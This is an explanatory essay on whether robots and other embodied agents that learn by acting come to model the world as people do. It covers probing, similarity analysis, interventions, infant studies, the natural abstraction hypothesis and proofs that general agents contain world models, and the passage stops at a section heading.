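# Whether AI systems that learn by physical interaction come to model the world as people do, and what that means for mutual understanding

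## What would it mean for a machine's world model to resemble a person's?

A world model is an internal representation of an environment's hidden state and of how actions change it, which can be used for prediction. People appear to have one. Someone who slides a cup off a table expects it to fall, and would be startled if it hung in the air. Some artificial systems also predict the results of actions. Those that learn through a real or simulated body, so that their movements affect what they sense next, are called embodied agents.

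According to one argument about embodied agents, a system that learns by acting on physical objects will form concepts like ours because it has to deal with the same cups, tables and gravity. The second step of the argument is that such concepts would give the system's words the same meaning as ours and let people and machines understand each other. This step depends on grounding, which is whatever connects a word or internal state to the thing in the world that it is about. It also depends on common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation know, and know that they share.

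A robot's internal workings can resemble a person's in several ways. Researchers test for each with different tools, and it is easy to mistake success on one kind of resemblance for success on another.

### A robot that learns to move cups

Picture a robot arm with a camera, which has to move cups from a table to a shelf. At any moment the table has a true state: where each cup stands, how heavy it is, whether there is coffee in it. The robot does not receive that state. It receives an observation, made up of a camera image and some readings from its joints, and a cup behind a cereal box belongs to the state but not to the image. The robot acts, the state changes, and a new observation arrives. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this loop in two lines:

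next state ~ p( · | state, action, environment)

observation ~ p( · | state, environment)

The sign "~ p" means "drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on what follows the bar". The environment is this particular kitchen.

A policy is the learned rule that maps an agent's observations and goal to an action. In Zhu's version, the rule uses the whole history of observations and actions, which can include information missing from the current image. For example, an earlier image may show the cup that is now hidden behind the box, and the agent can tell a cup's weight only after pushing it.

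In reinforcement learning the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. An engineer might award one point for each cup that ends up standing on the shelf. The arm begins by flailing. After each batch of attempts an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the movements which led to more points become more probable, and the cycle repeats, often for millions of steps. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, gives the quantity to maximise as the expected sum of γ^t × r_t over a whole run, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A push that earns nothing now but clears the way to a cup can therefore still pay. Nothing in the formula mentions cups, solidity or gravity. If the robot comes to represent any of these, it does so because they help it to earn points, or as a by-product.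 (Robots also learn by imitation learning, in which the policy copies recorded actions, and by passive learning from text, images or video that they did not cause or choose.)

The resemblance also depends on the body, because the actions an object makes possible, called its affordances, differ from one body to another. A person can hook a finger through a mug's handle, but a suction gripper has to hold the mug by its smooth side, and the handle gets in the way.

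### Knowing where the cup is and knowing what a push will do

Zhu calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", and Oh also complains that the literature uses the term inconsistently. Most importantly here, researchers use it for both representations of the present state and predictive models. A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that the system uses to produce behaviour. A representation of the present state might carry the information that a cup is 30 centimetres to the left of a box. A predictive model adds where the cup will be if a robot arm pushes it.

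*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adopts the state sense and defines it precisely, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room into an image, the early part of a network turns the image into internal activity, and the later part turns that activity into motor commands. The network contains a world model, under this definition, if a simple function can read the robot's position on a floor plan from the internal activity. That is, g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w of the room, where α is the camera, f₁ the early part of the network, g the simple reading function, and φ the map from the real room to the floor plan. Both g and φ must be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could produce almost any output from almost any activity, which would make the definition empty. The definition does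 not require the network to contain any information about what would happen if the vacuum cleaner turned left. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave actions to later work.

A system can encode the present state of its environment well without reliably predicting what happens next. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) is an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, a system that compresses images into a short internal code and learns to predict how the code will change. In a simulated pair of rooms joined by a door, a linear readout of the code recovered the agent's position with a correlation above 0.997. The code also avoided collapse (the failure in which every image ends up with much the same code), even in training runs where the prediction error never stabilized.

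Zhu distinguishes passive prediction, which learns regularities from observation, from prediction conditioned on an action. A network that has watched many hours of kitchen video may predict that a cup beside a moving elbow will fall, yet be unable to predict what would happen if it pushed the cup itself. Oh uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of association ("what is likely, given what I see?"), intervention ("what if I do this?") and counterfactuals ("what if I had acted differently?"). The two-step argument needs a world model in the fuller sense, one that represents both state and the effects of actions. Someone who could locate every cup in the room but had no idea that cups fall would not have our concept of a cup. A model that represents only state is more clearly called a "state representation".

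### Three kinds of resemblance

Saying that a trained robot's model of cups resembles a person's could mean three things. Behavioural resemblance means that the robot acts as people do in the same tests, looking for a hidden cup where a person would look and making mistakes where a person would. Structural resemblance means that the robot's network represents objects as similar when people treat them as similar. Causal resemblance means that the robot's internal states play the same role in producing behaviour as a person's do. A person reaches round a box because they believe the cup is there, so in the robot, the pattern that encodes the cup's position must also steer the arm.

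A system can behave correctly without having a model of the world. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say it has a model of the game. Similarly, a robot that had memorised one movement for each of a thousand table layouts would look competent until it was given a new layout.

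The gap persists in networks that do not memorise. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically, as their weights change in a random walk. Where the task left the internal code free to vary, similarity scores changed unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. The scores stayed steady only for solutions whose form the task determined. Test results can also overstate how alike two networks are. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), two networks may agree closely on one set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and then diverge on unfamiliar ones.

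Structure also does not guarantee that a representation affects behavior. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which a robot's internal activity has two parts. One contains a perfect map of the room, but the later layers read only the other. An analyst who examined both parts would find the map, even though it had no effect on how the robot moved.

Some evidence does link similar representations to similar function. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that as the representational similarity of two networks approached 1, the chance that they performed alike (an accuracy ratio above 0.95) approached certainty. The converse failed on the same measures, since networks with low similarity often functioned alike too. But the result concerns near-perfect similarity and what the information in a layer makes possible, so it does not settle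 whether a given robot's later layers use that information.

### Probes and their baselines

Most claims that a network "represents" something are based on a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. For the cup robot, a researcher would freeze the network, run several thousand camera frames through it, and record the activity in one layer and the true position of the cup for each frame. She would then use most of the frames to fit a formula for the position, usually a weighted sum of the activities, and test it on the rest. The usual score is R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

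Suppose the probe scores 0.85. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks what such a score should be compared with. The comparison matters a great deal because a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a linear formula can often recover enough of the input to score well. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, noticed that the first layers of a digit-recognising network provided useful features before any training.

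*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examines a network trained to build molecules step by step. A probe predicted the drug-likeness of 32,054 molecules from the trained network's activity with a score of 0.586, and the score was 0.581 for the same architecture with random weights. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had clearly changed something, but the probes could not detect what.

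*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* extends the warning to neuroscience. It reports units resembling the brain's "place cells", which respond to particular locations, in both image-recognition networks and untrained networks. One of its reviewers replied that linearly decoding position from a large number of units is a weak test of spatial information. That objection counts against both the paper's larger conclusions about the brain and any claim that decodable position proves a robot understands space.

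The untrained network is a necessary baseline but not always a sufficient one. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two learned simulators of the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Probes recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly from the simulators, but also from the raw pixels (R² of 0.9989), while probes on a random network failed badly (−1.14). Comparing the simulators only with the random network would therefore have credited them with learning something that could already be read from the image. For the ball's horizontal position, raw pixels gave −1.31, against 0.85 and 0.81 for the two simulators, so the networks had made that information easier to recover. Li and colleagues build this check into their definition by calling a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it straight from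 the input.

A probe can also mislead by learning the task itself. Belinkov describes a control, devised by Hewitt and Liang, in which the researcher trains the probe on random labels that it can get right only by memorising them. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its success reflects the probe much more than the network.

These controls help show whether the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained language models on data in which a chosen property never varied, so the models didn't need to track it. They found that a probe could still learn to predict the property.

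### Similarity analysis, with four objects

A probe requires the researcher to choose the quantity in advance. Representational similarity analysis instead compares two systems by whether they treat the same pairs of items as alike or different. Because it compares the distances between patterns rather than the patterns themselves, it can compare a person with a robot even though no unit in the robot's network corresponds to a particular neuron or thought.

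*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes a method in which the researcher presents N items, records the response to each, and fills an N × N table with the dissimilarity of every pair of responses. For people, the table can come from behaviour. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* draws on data from participants who arranged pictures of objects on a screen, placing similar ones close together. Researchers then often compare the human and machine tables with a Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the pairs. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no consistent relation.

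In an invented example, people rank the six possible pairs of a mug, a glass, a jar and a bowl from 1 (most alike) to 6 (least alike). For each of two robots, a researcher ranks the same pairs by the distance between the robot's internal patterns for the two objects. Robot 2's patterns reflect how easy each object is to grasp, which depends on how wide the gripper must open and how readily the object slips.

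| Pair | People | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug–glass | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| mug–jar | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| mug–bowl | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| glass–jar | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| glass–bowl | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| jar–bowl | 6 | 5 | 3 |

When no ranks are tied, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For six pairs, the denominator is 210. Robot 1's ranking differs from people's by one place on four pairs, so D = 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Robot 2's ranking differs by three places on four pairs, so D = 36 and the correlation is 1 − 216/210, or −0.03.

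The 0.89 indicates that robot 1 orders these six pairs nearly as people do, but not why. People may be thinking about what the objects are for, while the robot may be responding to their outlines. The images alone could also produce the match. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that two random networks can look alike simply because both inherit the similarities among their inputs. This comparison therefore also needs the untrained network as a baseline.

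Four objects are also far too few. A common check is to shuffle the item labels many times and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* used 1,000 shuffles and required the real score to beat 95% of them. Four objects allow only 24 labellings, and three of these (one in eight) score 0.89 or higher, so Robot 1 would fail the test.

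The score of −0.03 means that robot 2's ordering of these pairs has no overall relation to the people's. A fully opposite ordering would give −1. The score does not show that the robot cannot tell a mug from a jar, or that it would do worse at putting mugs on shelves. People might even agree with the robot's ordering if asked to sort by ease of grasping instead of general likeness. A network can also encode kinds of object weakly and grip widths strongly, and the grip widths will then dominate the score. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports this sort of distortion in networks that each had to output two features. The similarity scores did not correspond neatly to the features the networks shared.

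Swapping the labels "mug" and "jar" in robot 2's column of the table makes its ranking identical to the people's. The two patterns of distances have the same shape, but the object nearest to all the others is the mug for people and the jar for robot 2. (Robot 1's ranking also needs a swap, of "glass" and "jar", to match the people's exactly.) A match of shape is therefore not enough, because it also matters which real object is at which point, and the distances alone do not determine that.

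### Interventions

Researchers can test whether a system uses a representation by changing it and observing how the system's behaviour changes. Suppose a probe has found the direction in a robot's internal activity that corresponds to "cup on the left". While the camera shows a cup on the right, the researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the activity. If the arm now reaches left, the robot uses that direction to guide its reach. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) applies this test to a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The researchers flipped a tile in the network's internal record of the board and checked whether its next predictions fitted the altered board or the real one.

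*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the cups. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning to push boxes onto targets in Sokoban, a puzzle on a small grid. Using linear probes, the researchers could read, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it, whether a box would later leave it, and the direction of each move. They then designed levels with a short route, which the agent takes without intervention, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

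Editing the third of the agent's three layers worked in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own path and 80.6% for a box's path. Random patterns of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The gap for boxes was much smaller in the first layer, where the edits worked in 56.2% of cases and random patterns in 31.5%.

The comparison with random patterns makes the result persuasive, since a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network. Zhang's interventions on the Breakout simulator are weaker evidence because Zhang reported no comparison with random directions. Stronger pushes along the probe's direction produced larger changes in the simulator's predictions, with correlations of about 0.97, but Zhang measured the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved where the edit implied.

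Even a clean intervention on a machine gives evidence about only the machine's side of the comparison. Researchers can't add a chosen vector to a person's neural activity while they reach for a cup. They have to study the causal role of human concepts with less precise methods, such as studying people with brain injuries, or telling people something false about where the cup is and seeing where they look.

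### Surprise at impossible events

The remaining tool comes from research on infants, who cannot answer questions. Psychologists show a baby two closely matched scenes, one possible and one impossible. For example, a screen hides a cup in both scenes, and when the screen drops, the cup is still there in one and gone in the other. If babies look longer when the cup is gone, the psychologists infer that they expected it to be there. Object permanence means treating an object as still existing when one cannot perceive it.

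The machine version replaces looking time with prediction error. The researcher feeds the model the same two clips and measures how badly it predicted each frame from the earlier ones. This error is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the frame, or else the distance between the predicted and actual frames. The model passes a pair if the impossible clip has the higher total error. Random guessing would pass 50% of pairs on average.

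The validity of these tests depends mostly on how well the clips are matched. When a cup vanishes, the picture also changes, and a model may respond to that change without any expectation about objects. Critics have raised a similar worry about babies, who may look longer at anything that looks new. Good tests therefore use the same frames in both the possible and the impossible versions, so that only their order or combination breaks the rule.

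Surprise tests also require a system that makes predictions. If a policy outputs only arm movements, a researcher must either train a predictor on top of it, and risk testing the predictor instead of the policy, or judge the policy by the arm's movements. Even a robot that does make predictions could register high surprise when a cup vanishes behind a screen, yet never reach behind the screen for a hidden cup, if its predictions don't influence its actions.

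## Why expect learning by acting to produce human-like concepts?

The first step of the argument, from physical interaction to human-like concepts, needs four premises:

1. Robots and people deal with the same objects, which obey the same physical laws.
2. A system that succeeds at many tasks with those objects must be able to predict what its actions will do.
3. Only a few economical summaries of the world's regularities are good enough for such predictions, so different learners arrive at the same ones.
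4. Human words for physical things are labels for those summaries.

Together, these premises imply that a robot that has learned to handle cups will have a concept of a cup close to ours, to which the word "cup" can then be attached. The premise about shared objects and laws is almost a truism, although a robot with a camera and a gripper experiences a cup differently from a person, who has hands and gets thirsty.

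Different researchers defend the others. *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (Smith and Gasser, 2005) uses research on infants to argue that intelligence grows out of acting in a physical world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that success requires prediction. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the case for shared summaries and for words as their labels.

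### What infants learn by moving

Smith and Gasser advise people who build intelligent agents to give an agent several senses, let it develop gradually, put it in a physical world, let it explore, surround it with helpful partners and teach it a language.

One of Smith and Gasser's examples concerns transparent boxes. The psychologist Adele Diamond put toys under boxes with an opening on one side, and found that nine-month-old infants retrieved a toy less easily from a transparent box than from an opaque one, because they tried to reach straight through the transparent wall. Titzer, Thelen and Smith then gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets to play with at home. A month later, the infants who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the openings in Diamond's transparent boxes, while the others failed, as Diamond's infants had. Smith and Gasser think the infants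 learned to see transparent surfaces by touching them, because having their hands stopped by a surface gave them a reason to notice the subtle visual cues that mark it.

Learning to crawl seems to have a similar effect. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget devised a task in which an experimenter hides a toy several times at place A, where the infant finds it, and then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, infants of eight to ten months reach for A again. Individual infants stop making this error when they begin to move around by themselves. When researchers put younger infants in walkers, which let them move around three to four months early, those infants also began to search correctly sooner.

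Both results suggest that experience with objects changes what a learner expects of them. They are weaker evidence that acting in particular causes the change, because no group in the bucket study looked at transparent buckets without touching them, and a walker lets an infant see more of the room as well as move through it.

### How acting separates causes from correlations

A more general reason to think acting matters is that an observer learns which events occur together, but two events can occur together because a third causes both.

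Suppose a spinning washing machine makes the cups in a kitchen rattle and the light flicker. The machine spins 20% of the time. While it spins, the light flickers in 90% of minutes and the cups rattle in 90%, independently of each other. The rest of the time, the light flickers in 5% of minutes and the cups rattle in 1%. A robot that only watches will find that the cups rattle in 74% of the minutes when the light flickers and in 3% of the others. It could easily conclude from this data that flickering the light rattles the cups.

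If the robot flicks the light switch itself at random moments, the cups rattle in 19% of those minutes, the same rate as overall. The robot's timing is unrelated to the washing machine, so these flickers don't indicate whether the machine is spinning. In Pearl's notation, P(rattle | flicker) is 0.74 while P(rattle | do(flicker)) is 0.19, and only the second predicts what the robot's action will achieve.

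The robot's touches have to be random. If it touched the switch only when the cups were already rattling, flickers and rattles would go together again, and its data would be as misleading as the observer's. Infants' aimless movements may be useful partly for this reason. Smith and Gasser describe an experiment in which a ribbon connects the ankle of an infant, sometimes only three months old, to an overhead mobile. The infant's spontaneous kicks jiggle the mobile, which lets the infant discover the connection, and within a few minutes the infant is kicking more than infants do when they look at a still mobile.

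Acting in this way only helps a learner answer questions about things it can change. A robot can test what a push does to a cup, but it has to learn about the weather by watching.

### Why different learners might reach the same summaries

Two systems could both predict the effects of their actions and still divide up the world differently. The natural abstraction hypothesis, as stated in Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), gives a reason to expect them to divide it up similarly. It holds that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away can be summarized in far fewer numbers than it would take to describe the whole system. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of learning systems will come to use approximately the same ones.

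A ceramic cup contains trillions of trillions of atoms, and a complete description would give the position and velocity of each. Someone across the room who wants to catch the cup needs about a dozen numbers, three each for its position, velocity, orientation and spin. The jiggling of individual atoms averages out at that distance. A robot built to catch the cup would need the same numbers, or others that carry the same information, whatever kind of network it had.

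Wentworth connects this to language in the discussion below *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that no two are arbitrarily close together. People may use different ones, since a tribe on an island near the equator may never need a concept of snow. But two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow will not have slightly different concepts of it. This would explain how someone can learn a word from a few examples. A few examples of snow could pick out one concept from a fairly short list, but not one set of atomic configurations from all the possible ones.

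A reader in the same discussion separated a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique abstraction hypothesis". The success of science supports the first, that useful low-dimensional summaries exist. For a robot's concepts to match ours, each thing would also need to have only one good summary, or very few.

The flying cup shows the difference between these claims. A network could store the dozen numbers as twelve different weighted sums of all the originals. As long as this mixing is reversible, the network loses no information and can predict the cup's flight equally well, even though none of its twelve numbers is the cup's height. Physics determines how much information the network has to track, but the network can divide that information among its numbers in many ways.

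People also use different summaries for the same task. Another reader gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island beside their route and track its position against the stars, while modern sailors imagine looking down on a map. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge in case of trouble, although the navigators sometimes invented it. According to a further comment, the best way to compress information without loss does not depend on its intended use, but a learner with limited memory must discard some information, and what it keeps depends on its goals.

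One can accept that learners converge without accepting Wentworth's account of why. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a detailed critique of his research, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical description of those abstractions as redundant information. (Information is redundant if many parts of a system carry it, as every part of a cup's rim carries information about the cup's tilt.) It also criticizes the research's progress. Convergence may not require action, since according to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways.

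Smith and Gasser argue that words help to create categories, which makes their work awkward support for the idea that words label summaries learners already have. A child who has learned enough names for things like balls and cups notices that names for solid objects usually go with shapes. The child can then hear a new name once and extend it to other things of the same shape. Because people learn how to sort things partly from words, members of a community that shares its words come to sort things in similar ways. If this is right, some of the agreement between two people's concepts comes from their shared language, and a robot that had learned only by handling cups would lack that help.

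### Brooks's case against internal models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the premise that success requires prediction. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, *Intelligence without representation* (1991) proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour could emerge from loops of perception and action in agents that never learn explicit representations of their surroundings.

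A robot can keep its gripper above a cup on a moving tray without predicting where the cup will go. If the cup drifts left in the camera image, the robot moves its gripper left and takes another image. Errors do not build up, because each new image replaces the last. A robot that followed an internal model of the tray would go wrong whenever the model was wrong.

Smith and Gasser give some evidence for Brooks's view. The alternating leg movements of walking can come from the physics of two coupled pendulums, so a walking body does not need to store the pattern. People also fail to notice changes in a scene in front of them, apparently because they do not memorise details that they can look at.

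Toddlers also use locations in the world to help them remember things. In one experiment, a child played with one toy on the right side of a table and another on the left. Once both toys were gone, the experimenter directed the child's attention to the right side of the table and said a new word. The child took the word to be the name of the toy that had been there. To do this, the child needed only to link the word to a place, without reasoning about what the speaker had in mind.

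Smith (2005), in *Cognition as a dynamic system*, argues against using concepts separate from perceiving and acting to explain why people's thinking is stable. So Smith, who is among the researchers arguing that acting builds intelligence, doubts that it builds the sort of internal concepts the two-step argument needs.

Agents with no built-in model now handle a wide range of tasks, and Richens and colleagues concede that this largely supports Brooks's view. But such agents can still develop a model themselves. Bush and colleagues studied one such agent, trained to play Sokoban, and found that it formed internal plans that steered its moves.

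Looking again also helps little when a robot has to commit to an action before it can see the result. Before it picks up a stack of four cups, it cannot observe whether the stack will slip on the way to the shelf. The proof by Richens and colleagues is about choices of this kind.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is roughly that if an agent is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals, a researcher can work out how the environment responds to actions using only the agent's policy.

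The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must have at least two actions. The next state must depend only on the present state and the action, with probabilities that never change, and the agent must observe the whole state. It must be possible to get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage such as a smashed china cup. The researcher wants to find P, the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. A complete table of these probabilities is the world model.

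The agent's policy always returns the same action for the same goal and history. A goal consists of sub-goals, each of which requires something to be true now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a chain, such as "cup in the sink, then cup on the shelf", and a goal can have several alternative chains, any one of which satisfies it. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain.

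The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. The assumption is only about competence, so the agent can have any architecture or training.

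### Extracting the model with either-or goals

Suppose a plastic cup stands at the edge of a table, and a nudge knocks it off with probability P = 0.3. A researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can move left first and then nudge the cup 25 times, each time from the edge, with at most k falls. Or it can move right first and then do the same, with more than k falls. The robot can't control how often the cup falls, so it can improve its chances only by choosing the more probable alternative. Its first move shows the researcher which one it chose.

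The robot should move right when k is 0, because at least one fall in 25 nudges is almost certain, and left when k is 25, because more than 25 falls are impossible, so its choice has to switch somewhere in between. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most 6 falls is 34% and the chance of at most 7 is 51%, so an ideal agent switches at k = 7. The researcher then estimates P as 7/25, or 0.28.

An agent with δ = 0.1 can choose either alternative at k = 7, because the two are so close, at 51% and 49%. It therefore switches at 7 or 8, and the estimate is 0.28 or 0.32. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome lets the researcher recover the whole model without looking inside the robot.

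### How accurate the model must be

The general guarantee comes from the same reasoning. Let N be the number of attempts and k\* the value of k at which the agent switches. By the definition of δ, the number of falls has a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of being k\* or more, and at least the same probability of being k\* or less. So k\* cannot be far out in either tail of the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then gives

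(k\* − NP)² ≤ NP(1 − P) / (1 − δ)

Each attempt has two sub-goals, nudging the cup from the edge and getting the required outcome. The opening move adds one more, so N attempts make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Writing P̂ for the estimate k\*/N and substituting for N gives the theorem's bound:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound works out as follows.

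| True probability P | Goal depth n | Attempts N | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 250 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 25 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 501 | 250 | 0.007 |

Ten times as many attempts cut the worst-case error to about a third. The actual error can be much smaller. In the example with P = 0.3, it was 0.02, while the bound is 0.097.

When P is 0.01, an error of 0.021 is about twice the probability itself. If a nudge knocks the cup off once in a hundred times, the chance of no falls in 25 nudges is 78%. Even an ideal agent will therefore always choose "at most k falls", as it would if the cup could never fall. To guarantee an estimate within a tenth of the true value, the agent would have to be competent at goals of depth 22,000. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited skill or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions,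 but in a kitchen the rare ones include most of the accidents.

Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate, because the bound depends on depth n and failure rate δ only through the product (n − 1)(1 − δ). An agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, has the same bound at depth 451 as an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 51. Under a sharper result for small δ and large n, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

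### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the next state. Suppose the goal is for the cup to be upright after the next push. The robot has to choose a slow push over a fast one if the slow push is safer, but it makes the same choice whether the cup's chances of staying upright are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. In the extreme case where every action has the same effects, any choice is perfect, and P could be anything from 0 to 1.

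So Brooks could still be right about some robots. The gripper that follows a cup on a moving tray pursues one immediate goal after another, and the theorem doesn't imply that it has a model of the tray. That exception doesn't cover a robot that decides whether to carry four cups at once, because it has to consider more than its immediate goal.

### Testing the extraction method

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and used a simplified version of the either-or goals to recover the probabilities. At a maximum depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's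 assumption about δ.

However, the researchers had designed these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction procedure can recover an existing model from the agents' choices alone. It does not show a model emerging in a system designed without one, which is the case that matters in the dispute with Brooks.

Another possible objection is that the proof is circular, since an agent that can bet well on how often a cup will fall must, almost by definition, contain information about how likely the cup is to fall. The proof also uses goals that no one gives a kitchen robot, such as knocking a cup off the table more than seven times in 25. Richens and colleagues note that the proof needs only n different goals and expect other sets of simple tasks to work too.

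*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves the result with much simpler goals. In the original proof, the single goal of exactly 7 falls in 25 nudges covers 480,700 different sequences of events. Cifuentes's proof needs only two sequences at a time, such as "the cup falls on the next nudge" and "the cup stays up for s nudges in a row".

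With P = 0.3, the chance that the cup stays up is 0.34 for three nudges and 0.24 for four. An ideal agent will bet on the cup staying up when s is 3 and on a fall when s is 4, and these two choices place P between 0.276 and 0.318. The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original bound. Such goals are also closer to ordinary life, since someone who carries four cups one after another is betting that all four trips will go well.

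### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes also drops two of the original assumptions. The agent can now choose its actions partly at random, as many trained policies do, provided that δ is below 1/2. The limit is there because a robot that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, with no information about cups at all. For N attempts, the bound becomes

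|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, this gives 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501, so the guarantee is weaker than for agents that never choose at random.

Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent observes the whole state. The result still holds, but only the robot's opening choice between the alternatives requires any information about P. The goals still refer to the true state and have no deadline, so after that choice the robot can do as well as possible by moving at random until the right situations have come up often enough. The result therefore supports the two-step argument less than it may seem to, because the robot doesn't have to keep track of things it cannot see, as people do with cups.

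The result therefore holds even if every state looks the same to the robot. In that case, the robot could achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that the proof fails if the goals refer to observations instead of true states, and that it might fail if delay were penalized. The proof does not require the robot to keep track of a particular cup behind a particular box.

### The theorem does not supply the concepts

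Together, these proofs give good support to a limited version of the premise about prediction. An agent that is competent at enough multi-step goals must contain information about what its actions will do. Richens and colleagues note that this does not show how the agent uses that information or whether it plans with it.

The proofs start with a set of states defined by whoever sets up the problem, and recover the probabilities of moving between them. They therefore do not show that learners arrive at human concepts.

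Suppose two cups can each be on the table, in the sink or on the shelf, which makes nine arrangements. One robot stores the location of each cup separately. Another stores the whole arrangement as a single number from 1 to 9, along with a table of the probabilities that each action will lead from one number to another. If both robots assign the same probabilities to the results of each action, they can make the same choices, and a researcher would extract the same model from both.

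Only the first robot has anything like a concept of a cup. If someone adds a third cup, the first robot has to store only one more location, and it may be able to reuse what it has learned about the other two cups. The second robot now has to deal with 27 arrangements, and nothing in its table connects the new ones with the old.

Ten cups and ten places would give ten billion arrangements, making the table too large to be practical. A real robot would need a more compact description, and one in terms of objects is an obvious candidate. But this reasoning relies on the premise about economical summaries, which the theorem does not prove.

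The recovered probabilities can also leave out causal relations that people understand. Suppose that whenever a kettle gets hot, its light comes on within the same time step. Richens and colleagues show that when two features change together like this, the probabilities are almost always compatible with causation in either direction. A robot can plan well in that kitchen without information about which causes the other. It would need to get the direction right if the kettle's bulb burnt out. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that agents that adapt to enough changes of this sort must have learned a causal model.

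An agent could still acquire human concepts through the goals it is given. An agent that can pursue both "cup on the shelf" and "cup in the sink" must respond differently to the two, so if people write the goals, it has to respect the distinctions people draw. Its concepts would then resemble ours partly because of our instructions, and the resemblance might not extend beyond the distinctions used in those instructions.

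## How are robots and simulated agents trained today?

Most of the capable robots of 2026 learned mainly by copying people, and many run on networks that had already been trained on large amounts of human text and images. This makes the two-step argument harder to test. If such a robot represents cups much as people do, that may be because handling cups requires it, as the argument claims, or because the training data reflected how people categorize things.

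Human concepts can enter a system through pretraining text, demonstrations, rewards written by people, and simulators that programmers have already divided into objects. The main training methods differ in which of these they use and in how much the system learns from the results of its own actions.

### Reinforcement learning from scratch in a simulator

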